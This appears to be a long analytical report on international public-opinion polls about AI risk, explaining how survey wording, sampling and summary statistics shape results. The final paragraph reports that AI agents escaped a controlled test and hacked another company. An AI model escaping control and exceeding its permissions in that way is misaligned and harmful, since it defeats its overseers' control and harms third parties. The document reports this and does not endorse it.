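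Rethink Priorities tried to detect hidden opinions in its American survey of April 2023 by asking people what share of the population would call extinction by AI within ten years at least moderately likely. People who are embarrassed about their own opinion may still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who said so themselves. The gap could mean that some people hid their view, or only that they overestimated how alarmed others were. Forgetting about AI seems a simpler explanation than embarrassment for its low score in the British survey, which people completed online, with no interviewer to hide their views from.

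The low unprompted figure does not seem to be peculiar to one survey. Elsey and Moss cite earlier research by the Existential Risk Observatory, in which about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. The 9% measures salience, so it does not make the higher prompted figures wrong. It would be useful for predicting what people will bring up in conversation or demand from politicians. A prompted question is probably better for predicting how they would react if AI were already in the news.

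### Putting a number on extinction

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults to estimate the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It then adjusted the answers with a statistical model to make them representative of the population. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero. The median was 15% and the mean 26%.

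All of these figures describe the same answers. The mode is the most common answer, the median has half the answers below it and half above, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. Ten invented people can reproduce Rethink Priorities' results:

0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 25, 50, 70, 80

The mode is 1%, because two people gave that answer. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 10 and 20, which is 15%. The answers add up to 260, so the mean is 26%. The three highest answers contribute 200 of the 260. If the last person had said 100% instead of 80%, the mean would have been 28%, but the mode and median would not have changed.

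A journalist could write that Americans most often put the risk at 1% (the mode), that half of them put it at 15% or more (the median), or that they put it at 26% on average (the mean). The mode makes the public look calm, but only two of the ten people in the invented group gave that answer. The mean makes the public look alarmed, even though seven of the ten gave a lower number. The median is the fairest single figure, though hardly anyone may have given it. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole spread of answers.

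Individual answers are also less precise than they look, because people tend to give round numbers. Someone who answers 1% may mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and might have written 0.01% if the survey had encouraged decimals. Someone who answers 50% may mean "I have no idea". If a tenth of respondents wrote 50% for that reason, leaving them out would lower the mean from 26% to about 23%. The median would fall too, because 50% is above it.

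People don't translate words into numbers consistently either. In the April 2023 survey, 66% said extinction by AI was "not at all likely", but less than two months later only 13% put the chance at exactly zero. The April questions covered periods of 10 and 50 years, which explains part of the difference. Many people probably also use "not at all likely" for any chance too small to think about.

Rethink Priorities warns that people who answer in percentages may not understand what their numbers imply. One check would be to ask the same people about several causes of extinction. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the chances of separate causes cannot add up to more than 100%. If someone gave 26% to AI, 40% to nuclear war, 30% to climate change and 20% to a pandemic, the total would be 116%, so at least one number would be too high. Rethink Priorities proposed asking about a range of threats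 in future research, partly to see how people rate AI compared with the others.

The public's median estimate of 15% is higher than the 5–10% that Rethink Priorities cites as the median in a survey of AI researchers. But the comparison depends on which summary is used, because the public's most common answer was far below the researchers' median. A 15% estimate is also consistent with few people choosing AI from a list of possible causes of extinction. Someone who gives AI a 15% chance and nuclear war a 30% chance is seriously worried about AI, but will still choose nuclear war as the most likely cause.

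### American concern from 2023 to 2026

YouGov has repeated its question about AI ending the human race several times in the United States. These are its results for all adults.

| Interviews | Number of adults | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% |
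| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 45% |

Concern fell by about ten points after April 2023 and had almost recovered by April 2026. The November 2023 figures come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and the late 2024 low point comes from a report by MarketingProfs, a marketing publisher.

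To check whether the recovery could be luck, it is necessary to allow for weighting. If the weights average 1 and have a standard deviation of s, a common approximation is:

margin after weighting = simple margin × √(1 + s²)

For the April 2026 poll, s was 0.809, so the multiplier is about 1.29. This raises the simple margin of 3.0 points to 3.8, the figure YouGov published. Assuming similar weights in both polls, the margin for the difference between late 2024 and April 2026 is about 5.2 points. The nine-point rise over that period is well above this margin, but the one-point difference between April 2023 and April 2026 is too small to indicate a change.

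The American public had probably become a little more concerned about AI, although the table suggests that opinion had returned to where it started. Between November 2023 and April 2026, the share who were not sure rose from 11% to 18%, while the share who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 47% to 38%. Among those who took a side, the concerned share rose from 48% to 54%, a rise slightly larger than its margin of error.

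In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may partly explain the difference, because younger people tend to use AI more, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

The most striking change is that liberals have become more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest reading, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals is almost certainly real, since its margin of error would be about ten points even if each poll included only about 300 liberals.

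Questions that limit the number of choices show a different partisan pattern. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans but only 12% of Democrats chose AI from YouGov's list. That gap is within the margin of error of about seven points, but Rethink Priorities had found the same order in April 2023, when 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats called AI the single likeliest cause. A plausible explanation is that more Democrats chose climate change (56%, compared with 12% of Republicans, in the August survey), which left them with fewer choices for anything else. Elsey and Moss suggest the same reason for an unexpected British result, in which voters for the right-wing party Reform UK seemed the most likely to name AI. Countries that worry a lot about climate change could also rank lower for AI on a list than they would on a rating scale.

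## Surveys that reach middle-income countries: Ipsos, Melbourne–KPMG and Public First

Deltapoll, YouGov and Seismic interviewed people mainly in rich countries. A few organisations have asked about AI's dangers in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and other middle-income countries. Their results suggest that worry about AI is roughly as common there as in rich countries, although the samples often miss people who are poor, rural or offline.

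### Four AI threats in 30 countries

Three days before Deltapoll began its interviews in October 2023, the polling company Ipsos finished a larger survey for the Halifax International Security Forum, an annual defence conference in Canada. Ipsos asked 23,220 adults in 30 countries how worried they were about four threats from AI. The table shows the share who were "very" or "somewhat" worried, based on the national results in *Citizens of 30 Countries Assess Threats and Engagement in International Affairs* (Bricker, 2023). The last two columns average those results for the 14 emerging and 16 advanced economies, as the International Monetary Fund classifies them.

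| AI threat | 30-country average | Highest | Lowest | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 69% | Indonesia, 81% | India, 54% | 70% | 69% |
| Hacking tools | 74% | Indonesia and Peru, 83% | India, 55% | 75% | 73% |
| Deepfakes | 75% | Indonesia, 89% | India, 55% | 76% | 74% |
| Surveillance | 73% | Indonesia, 84% | India, 56% | 74% | 71% |

The two groups of countries never differed by more than about three points, but countries within each group differed much more. Among the advanced economies, 75% of people in the Netherlands were worried about autonomous weapons, compared with 60% in Japan and Sweden.

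Ipsos's item on hacking tools mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals, so it resembles Deltapoll's question about cyberattacks. Ipsos found that 73% of Britons and 76% of Americans were worried, while Deltapoll found 70% and 69%. The results are close for Britain and fairly close for the United States.

The order of countries in the middle of the ranking means little. On autonomous weapons, 18 of the 30 results fall between 67% and 73%. Ipsos interviewed about 500 people in each of 18 countries, and the margin of error for a gap between two such samples is nearly six points. For a single sample of 500, Ipsos gives a margin of plus or minus five points.

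Nationality also explains very little of the variation in people's answers. If each answer counts as either worried or not worried, the part of the variation that lies between countries is:

share between countries = variance of the national fractions / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the average fraction who were worried. For autonomous weapons, the variance of the 30 national fractions is about 0.003, and p(1 − p) is 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.21. Differences between countries therefore account for roughly 1.4% of the variation, and the rest is between people in the same country. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports a share of 5–7% for questions about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery, using International Social Survey Programme data from 29 countries. The Philippines, a middle-income country, had the highest concern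 on all three.

Ipsos counts every country equally in its averages, so Ireland has as much influence as India. About two fifths of the people in the 30 countries live in India, where worry was lowest. Weighting the countries by population would lower the average for autonomous weapons from 69% to about 64%.

To measure views on loss of control, Ipsos asked people to imagine that an AI-based defence system had broken free of human control. On average, 43% were confident that their government could respond effectively, ranging from 31% in France to 70% in India. This question measures trust in a government's competence, and people who have that trust may still fear the event. Indonesians, for example, were the most worried about autonomous weapons but the second most confident in their government (65%). Ipsos' *Global Advisor* page gives the same 43% and also reports that six in ten people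 saw a threat from AI-based defence systems.

In a November 2025 press release on the forum's continuing survey, *Disinformation, hacking seen as top threats; Reputation of America drops*, Ipsos (2025) reported that disinformation and hacking were the joint top threats for the second year in a row, with 77% considering each a real threat. That figure does not show a rise from the 74% who were worried about AI hacking tools in 2023, because the later question was about hacking for fraud or espionage and did not mention AI.

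### The people whom online surveys miss

Ipsos conducted its 2023 survey online everywhere except India. Bricker warns that the samples in 13 countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and that the results reflect its more "connected" part. Ten of the 13 are emerging economies: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Thailand and Turkey. The other three are Ireland, New Zealand and Singapore.

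The size of the resulting error depends on how many people the panel cannot reach and how different their opinions are:

error = (1 − c) × (p₁ − p₂)

Here c is the fraction of adults the panel can reach, p₁ is the fraction of them who are worried, and p₂ is the fraction of all other adults who are worried. If a panel can reach 70% of adults, and 80% of them are worried but only 50% of the others are, the poll will show 80% when the true figure is 71%. As with other online panels, weighting by age and sex doesn't remove this error.

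Online samples could make a country look either more or less worried than it is. People without internet access may have heard little about AI and so have less reason to worry. But in the annual AI Monitor, a survey of 23,532 adults in 32 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that people with high incomes were the least nervous about AI. An affluent sample may therefore understate a country's nervousness.

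In India, Ipsos surveyed about 1,800 people face to face and 400 online. All lived in cities or towns and belonged to the upper or middle social classes, although about two thirds of Indians live in the countryside. Ipsos also used different methods in the two countries at opposite ends of the ranking, since Indonesians answered online and most Indians spoke to an interviewer.

The panel's limited reach probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two countries. Even if the panel could not reach 30% of Indonesian adults and none of those adults were worried about autonomous weapons, the national figure would still be 57%, above India's 54%. But the presence of an interviewer may also have changed Indians' answers.

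The largest of these surveys has an even more unusual Indian sample. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, with between 1,001 and 1,098 in each, from November 2024 to mid-January 2025. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree, as did 82% in Egypt, 78% in Nigeria and 76% in China, compared with 31% in Germany.

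Such samples may explain part of the study's finding that people in emerging economies use AI more. In India and Nigeria, 92% of respondents said they used it at least every few months, compared with 43% in the Netherlands. The differences between countries remained when Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education, so it is less likely that education alone produced them. But these controls compare Indian graduates on a panel with German graduates on a panel, and can't show what Indians who are not online think.

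### Concern about risks and experience of harm

Gillespie and colleagues asked people "How concerned are you about these potential negative outcomes" of AI and listed 13 outcomes. They counted people as concerned if they chose at least "a moderate extent", the middle of five answers.

The researchers also randomly assigned each respondent to answer about AI in general, generative AI (which produces text or images), AI in healthcare, or AI that helps managers hire and promote staff. Only about a quarter of the sample therefore answered about AI in general.

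A separate question covered whether people had personally experienced or observed each outcome. The table shows some of the results.

| Negative outcome | Concerned | Experienced or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risks | 85% | 44% |
| Loss of human interaction | 83% | 55% |
| Misinformation or disinformation | 82% | 52% |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 81% | 40% |
| Job loss | 80% | 42% |
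| System failure | 79% | 46% |
| Inaccurate outcomes | 77% | 54% |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68% | 31% |

Cybersecurity ranked first for concern but sixth for experience. Many people have probably received an inaccurate answer from a chatbot, and they may be less concerned about it because the harm was small. Fewer have suffered a cyberattack, but people can imagine losing their savings in one.

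None of the 13 items was about loss of control. The closest was system failure, but that suggests an AI system that stops working rather than one that humans cannot stop. "Manipulation or harmful use" could cover using AI to make a biological weapon, though respondents may equally have thought of scams or political propaganda.

On average across the 13 risks, 79% of respondents in advanced economies were concerned, compared with 78% in emerging ones. National averages ranged from 67% in China to 87% in Greece.

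The groups differed more in their feelings about AI. In advanced economies, 64% were at least moderately worried and 61% at least moderately optimistic. In emerging economies, the figures were 56% and 82%. Half of the people in emerging economies thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 38% in advanced economies. People in middle-income countries seem to recognise the same risks but expect more benefit from AI.

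Gallup found a similar mixture in a later survey of 37 countries. Optimism outweighed concern overall, although worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

The Melbourne figures on experience need more careful interpretation than those on concern. Gillespie and colleagues say in their summary that two in five people have experienced or observed negative outcomes from AI, but they asked only respondents who had experience of the kind of AI assigned to them. Those respondents made up 59% of the group assigned AI in general, 50% of the group assigned generative AI, 21% for AI in hiring and promotion, and 18% for AI in healthcare. If the four groups were the same size, only about 37%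 of the sample were asked. The 44% who reported a cybersecurity problem would then be about 16% of all respondents (0.44 × 0.37).

That 16% is a minimum, because someone with no experience of medical AI may still have received a scam message that AI wrote. The answers also combine harm people suffered with harm they only saw, so a respondent whose bank account was emptied and one who saw it happen to a colleague would both answer yes.

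The researchers had asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62% by the second survey, and in Brazil it rose from about half to 75%. Ipsos also found more nervousness than in 2022 in every country with earlier results, but almost all of the rise came within a year, as ChatGPT spread. Both surveys suggest that ChatGPT's arrival made people more worried about AI in many countries, including some middle-income ones.

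### AI among other global problems

Surveys that compare AI with other problems better show how much it matters to people. The Elders, a group of former presidents and other senior figures that Nelson Mandela founded, commissioned one in August 2024. It covered about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports that 60% considered AI a significant threat, compared with 71% for pandemics and 76% for climate change.

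A higher share of respondents, 80%, said they feared AI-driven cyberattacks when asked about them specifically. At least 20% therefore feared such attacks without calling AI a significant threat. In the same survey, 29% said they knew little or nothing about AI's risks, so at least 9% both said this and feared AI-driven cyberattacks.

AI seems to have moved up people's lists of problems by 2026. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Asked to look five years ahead, just over a third counted the development of AI as one of their main concerns, Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern*. That put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between powerful countries.

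Public First's result is far higher than the 6% of American voters who put AI among their two most important issues in The Argument's poll at about the same time. Public First asked about the next five years, and people may expect AI to become a bigger problem than it is now. Also, "just over a third" can't be interpreted without knowing how many problems were listed and how many each respondent could choose. With ten problems and three choices each, the average problem would get 30% even if people chose at random.

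Many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. Few surveys show, as this one does, that people think of loss of control without being given a list of dangers, although earlier questions about AI may have prompted some of these answers. "Many" could mean a twentieth of respondents or half of them, and "takes control" is as vague as "loss of control".

Views of AI's overall effect on society differed sharply between countries. Americans and Canadians were the most negative on balance, and Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Zhang and Johnson link this optimism to hopes for economic growth and wider opportunities.

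### India at both ends of the ranking

Indians were the least worried of 30 publics in the Ipsos survey of 2023. Two years later, young Indians appeared to be among the most worried in the world. *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, published by the research company GlobeScan in 2026, reports results for Generation Z (people born from about 1997 onwards) in 33 markets. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. In India, 40% of Generation Z called the dangers of AI a "very serious" problem, the same share as in the United States. The share was 39% in Indonesia, 13% in China and 12% in Japan.

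India's position also varied in other surveys.

| Survey | Interviews | Sample in India | Measure | India's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for the Halifax forum | September–October 2023 | Urban adults, mostly face to face | Worried about autonomous weapons (54%) | 30th of 30 |
| Melbourne–KPMG | November 2024–January 2025 | Online, 87% with a degree | Concerned about cybersecurity | 33rd of 47 |
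| GlobeScan | July–August 2025 | Online, Generation Z | AI's dangers "very serious" (40%) | Joint 1st of 33 |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | March–April 2026 | Adults under 75 | AI products make them nervous (63%) | Joint 5th of 32 |

Question wording explains some of this. GlobeScan asked about AI's dangers in general and reported only the strongest answer, while Ipsos asked about particular threats and combined two answers. If Indians tend to choose the ends of a scale, they will rank higher when pollsters count only the strongest answer.

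The 2023 survey shows how much the choice of question affects the results. Although Indians were the least worried about all four AI threats, 81% agreed that the revolution in digital technology would "undermine and destroy" democratic freedoms, the highest share in any of the 30 countries and well above the 59% average. Both sets of answers came from the same interviews, so neither the date nor the sample can explain the contrast. The statement was stronger and broader than the worry questions, and its agree-or-disagree format may have raised the result.

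Indonesia shows the opposite contrast. Indonesians were the most worried about AI threats in 2023, but in every year from 2023 to 2026 fewer than half (43–48%) told Ipsos that AI products and services made them nervous. These findings are compatible, since someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear a drone that chooses its own targets.

Indian opinion may also have changed between 2023 and 2025. In the Melbourne surveys, the share of Indians who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 72% in 2022 to 55% in 2024. Indians' average concern about the risks rose from 3.2 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, while the average for all 17 countries rose only from 3.3 to 3.4. Indian worry plausibly rose somewhat after the 2023 survey, though probably not enough to move India from last place to first.

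Age looks like a weaker explanation, although young people might worry more about AI because they are about to start their careers. In 2026, Ipsos found that on average 52% of people under 35 were nervous about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. The difference could be larger in India.

The change in the sample may matter most. Ipsos and GlobeScan have 24 countries in common. Across all 24, the rank correlation between worry about autonomous weapons and the "very serious" answers is about 0.33. Without India, it rises to a moderate 0.5 or so. The differences in question, year and age group applied to all 24 countries, but India was the only country where one survey relied mainly on face-to-face interviews and the other on an online sample.

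Face-to-face interviewers reach more people who know little about AI. When the Pew Research Center interviewed Indians face to face in 2025, only 14% had heard "a lot" about AI, Futurism reported. People who have barely heard of AI have little reason to worry about AI-powered hacking tools. They may also answer every item in much the same way, which would fit the 2023 results, where the four Indian figures differed by only two points.

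Ipsos could test this explanation by comparing the 400 Indians it interviewed online in 2023 with the 1,800 it interviewed in person. If the online group was much more worried, the low national figure would mainly reflect how people were interviewed. If the two groups gave similar answers, the questions and the passage of time would become more likely explanations.

India's high place in the GlobeScan results is unlikely to be due to chance. The company surveyed about 970 people per market, so if a fifth of them belonged to Generation Z, each percentage would be based on about 190 people. The margin of error for the 28-point gap between India and Japan would then be about eight points. But smaller gaps, such as the one between India and Kenya (34%), could easily be due to chance.

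China's position is more consistent than India's. It had the lowest average concern in the Melbourne study, came near the bottom in GlobeScan's results, and was below average in the AI Monitor, with 40% nervous. In Japan, only 31% said in 2026 that AI products made them nervous, but 70% had told the Melbourne researchers that they felt worried about AI. The Melbourne figure includes people who chose "moderately", the middle answer, so many of the Japanese respondents it counts may have been only mildly worried.

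## Pew's 25-country survey of general concern

Most of the surveys described so far sampled people who had joined an online panel. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center instead telephoned or visited people in 23 countries and used randomly recruited panels in two others. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that people were generally more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew's samples are among the best in this field, but its question did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

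### Reaching people who are offline

Outside the United States, interviewers questioned 28,333 adults between 8 January and 26 April 2025, or about 1,180 per country.

| Method | Countries |
|---|---|
| Telephone | Canada, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Face to face | Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey |
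| Panel recruited at random | Australia, United States |

These methods reach people whom opt-in panels miss, because interviewers can question someone who has never been online, either at the door or by phone. The researchers also choose whom to contact, so technology enthusiasts can't volunteer for the survey.

Online and in-person surveys found very different levels of exposure to AI in India. In the online Melbourne–KPMG survey, 92% of Indian respondents said they used AI at least every few months. Pew interviewed Indians in person soon afterwards, and only 46% had heard even a little about AI. Some people may use AI without knowing the term, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

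In the United States, Pew mails invitations to a random sample of addresses from a Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90–98% of the population. In each household, it invites the adult with the next birthday. Of the 5,023 panel members who answered the question about concern in June 2025, 181 answered by telephone. Pew also weights its American results by how often people use the internet, a trait that weighting by age and sex can miss.

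Many people selected at random don't take part. For a related American survey in March 2025, 11% of those approached had answered the original recruitment survey, 73% of those invited had then joined the panel, 35% of those who joined were still active, and 89% of the members sampled completed the questionnaire. Multiplying these gives an overall response rate of about 2.5%, which Pew rounds to 3%. Even a randomly selected sample may not represent the country exactly, because people who refuse may differ from those who take part in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

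### Concerned, excited or equally both

In its *Topline questionnaire* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. They could choose more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% |
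| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 1% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Spain | 39% | 38% | 19% | 3% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 42% | 16% | – |

Every country counts equally in the medians, whatever its population. Pew calculated each median separately, so the three medians don't have to add up to 100%.

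Pew's results do not support the headline of Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), which ranked countries on this question. The United States and Italy tied at 50%, and Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%) were within about three points, roughly the margin of error for a difference between the American sample and another country's. Pew also did not survey many countries, including China.

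The headline also leaves out people who said they were equally concerned and excited. This was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries, by Poushter and colleagues' count, and including it changes the ranking. Spain tied for seventh in the share of people who were mainly concerned and South Korea came last, but in both countries 77% were at least as concerned as excited. On that measure, South Korea rises to a tie for 17th, and Canada moves to first with 90%.

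People may choose Pew's middle answer, "equally both", because they have strong hopes and strong fears or because they feel little of either. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes excitement and nervousness as nearly equal worldwide and often felt by the same people, so many of those in the middle probably do have mixed feelings. Others may be only mildly concerned. When YouGov let Americans tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI in spring 2026, 47% ticked "concerned" and 54% "cautious", whereas nearly nine in ten Americans in Pew's surveys were at least as concerned as they were excited. People can overlook words on a list, but some who tell Pew "equally both" might well call themselves cautious rather than concerned.

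### Opinions from people who had heard nothing about AI

Pew's preceding question described AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much people had heard or read about it. The medians were 34% for "a lot", 47% for "a little" and 14% for "nothing at all". The share who had heard a lot ranged from 53% in Japan to 12% in Kenya and was strongly correlated with national income per person (0.81).

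Many people who had heard nothing about AI still told Pew how it made them feel. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing, and only 10% gave no answer to the question about their feelings. If interviewers put that question to everyone, as the questionnaire suggests, at least 39% of Kenyans had heard nothing but answered anyway. The same calculation gives minimums of 38% in Indonesia and 9% in India, where far more people gave no answer. Among Indians who answered, 26% were mainly concerned, so India's low figure of 19% among all respondents partly reflects its many missing answers.

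These respondents probably knew almost nothing about AI beyond the interviewer's description, which mentioned speech and pictures and was unlikely to make anyone think of a biological weapon. A probability sample should include such people even if they have no opinion about AI, but their answers are better evidence of first impressions of AI than of worry about its dangers.

In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. Among South Koreans, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But concern was not lower in countries where more people had heard a lot. Across the 25 countries, the share who had heard a lot and the share mainly concerned had a positive correlation of about 0.36, which is weak enough to be due to chance. Japan had the highest awareness and fairly low concern,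 while in Brazil only 22% had heard a lot but 48% were mainly concerned.

Differences within a country can be larger than those between countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. Young Greeks were about as likely to be mainly concerned as South Koreans overall, although Greece as a whole was among the five most concerned countries.

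### The 2026 survey

Pew asked about concern and excitement again in 2026, in 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports growing awareness of AI and, in some places, growing concern. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* ("People around the world said what they expect from AI"), by the Russian news agency АПН (2026), lists the countries with the highest shares of mainly concerned people.

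| Country | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 49% | 53% |
| United States | 50% | 52% |
| Brazil | 48% | 52% |
| Canada | 45% | 50% |

Except in the United States, where the samples are larger, each survey had about 1,180 people. A change between two surveys of that size has a margin of error of four points, and weighting makes it wider. The Canadian rise is only slightly larger than that. Countries at the top of a ranking are also more likely to have had a sample that overstated concern by chance. The four rises therefore suggest at most a modest increase, and they don't show what happened in the other 33 countries.

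Awareness changed more clearly. АПН reports that more than half of respondents in Britain, Italy, Australia, Sweden and the Netherlands had heard a lot about AI, up from between 41% and 46% a year earlier.

Since 2023, concern about AI has changed little among Americans overall but much more within some age groups. In June 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 Americans and found 52% mainly concerned, up from 37% in 2021. Almost all of that rise had happened by August 2023. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, according to Pew's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. АПН also attributes recent rises in concern in other countries to young people, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

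АПН names only five countries in Pew's survey where more people were excited than concerned: Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh. Gallup's 37-country survey, which Diego-Rosell published five days after Pew's 2026 results, found nearly the opposite, with positive feelings more common than negative ones in 34 countries. The surveys may have covered different countries, but the differences between their questions probably explain more of the gap.

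Pew's middle option could explain part of this contrast, because people who lean towards optimism but have some concerns can choose "equally both". But in the Netherlands, a fairly typical country in 2025, 34% were mainly concerned, 48% equally both and 16% mainly excited. More than two thirds of the middle group would have to lean towards excitement for the excited side to outnumber the concerned side. The wording probably contributes too, because "excited" is a stronger word than "concerned", and people who feel calmly positive about AI may not describe themselves as excited.

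### Why South Korea and Italy change places

In October 2023, Deltapoll found that more people in both South Korea and Italy said AI had benefits than said it had risks. Less than two years later, South Koreans were the least concerned in Pew's ranking and Italians were among the most concerned. Yet South Koreans had agreed most with the 2023 statement on extinction, and when YouGov polled Italians in 2025, 36% thought AI's benefits were greater than its risks and 22% thought the risks were greater.

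These results are compatible. In South Korea, 56% agreed with the extinction statement and 84% were not mainly concerned about AI in daily life, so if opinion did not change between the surveys, at least 40% of South Koreans were in both groups. Many of them were probably among the 61% who were equally concerned and excited.

The two 2025 results for Italy suggest that at least 28% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI but did not think its risks outweighed its benefits. That is more than half of those who were more concerned than excited.

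The passage of time is a weak explanation for the Italian contrast, because Pew and YouGov asked their questions in the same year. It could explain more of the South Korean contrast, since Koreans had well over a year between the surveys to get used to AI.

The way people were interviewed probably matters more for Italy. YouGov's respondents answered online and Pew's by telephone. In many countries, Pew found less concern among people who were online almost constantly. The difference was especially large in Greece, where 20% of them were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of people online less often. An online sample may therefore make Italians look more positive than they are. The interview method can't explain the gap between Italy and South Korea in Pew's results, because Pew telephoned people in both countries. Even among Italians under 35, the least concerned age group, 34% were mainly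 concerned, more than twice the share of all South Koreans.

The middle option explains some of that gap. If Pew had made people choose a side and the middle group had split evenly, about 47% of South Koreans and 69% of Italians would have been mainly concerned, and the gap would have shrunk from 34 points to 22. South Korea would have matched Italy's 69% only if about 86% of its middle group had chosen concern, which seems unlikely. So Italians probably feel more uneasy about AI in daily life than South Koreans, but by less than the published 34 points.

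Trust in government may be one reason concern about AI differs between countries. In 2025, 55% of South Koreans but only 37% of Italians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. Among Italians, 57% of those who were mainly excited about AI had this trust, compared with 27% of those who were mainly concerned. Distrust could make people more concerned about AI, or people who are pessimistic in general may distrust the government and dislike new technology.

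Pew's 2026 survey gives the clearest evidence that countries' ranking depends on the question asked. South Koreans were still more often excited than concerned about AI. But АПН reports that they tied with Australians as the most likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (76%), and were the most likely to expect it to widen the gap between rich and poor (54%). Americans were far more concerned about AI in daily life, but *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (TechSpot, 2026) confirms that they came third on jobs, at 71%. All these answers come from the same survey, so differences in year, sample or interview method can't explain the contrast.

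South Koreans seem to view using AI differently from what it will do to the economy. Bautista and colleagues found that people in South Korea and Japan were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery. They warn that general questions about AI can miss such differences. Pew's phrase "in daily life" probably makes people think of uses like these.

Pew's question also directs attention away from rare disasters. In Deltapoll's 2023 survey, Britons and Americans were within two points of each other on worry about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In Pew's 2025 survey, Americans were 11 points more likely than Britons to be mainly concerned. British opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the simpler explanation is that Pew measured something else. Americans may be more uneasy than Britons about AI at work or in the classroom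 without being any more afraid of an AI-made weapon.

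## American and British polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, American and British pollsters asked more directly about disaster than Pew had, because people who build AI had begun to warn publicly of one. At least six polling operations ran surveys within about three weeks. Respondents had access to roughly the same news, so large differences between the results come mainly from the questions and the samples.

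### The warnings and the polls

Early that month, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, then called on the top American AI companies to slow down together, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. OpenAI had also disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company, according to *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026).

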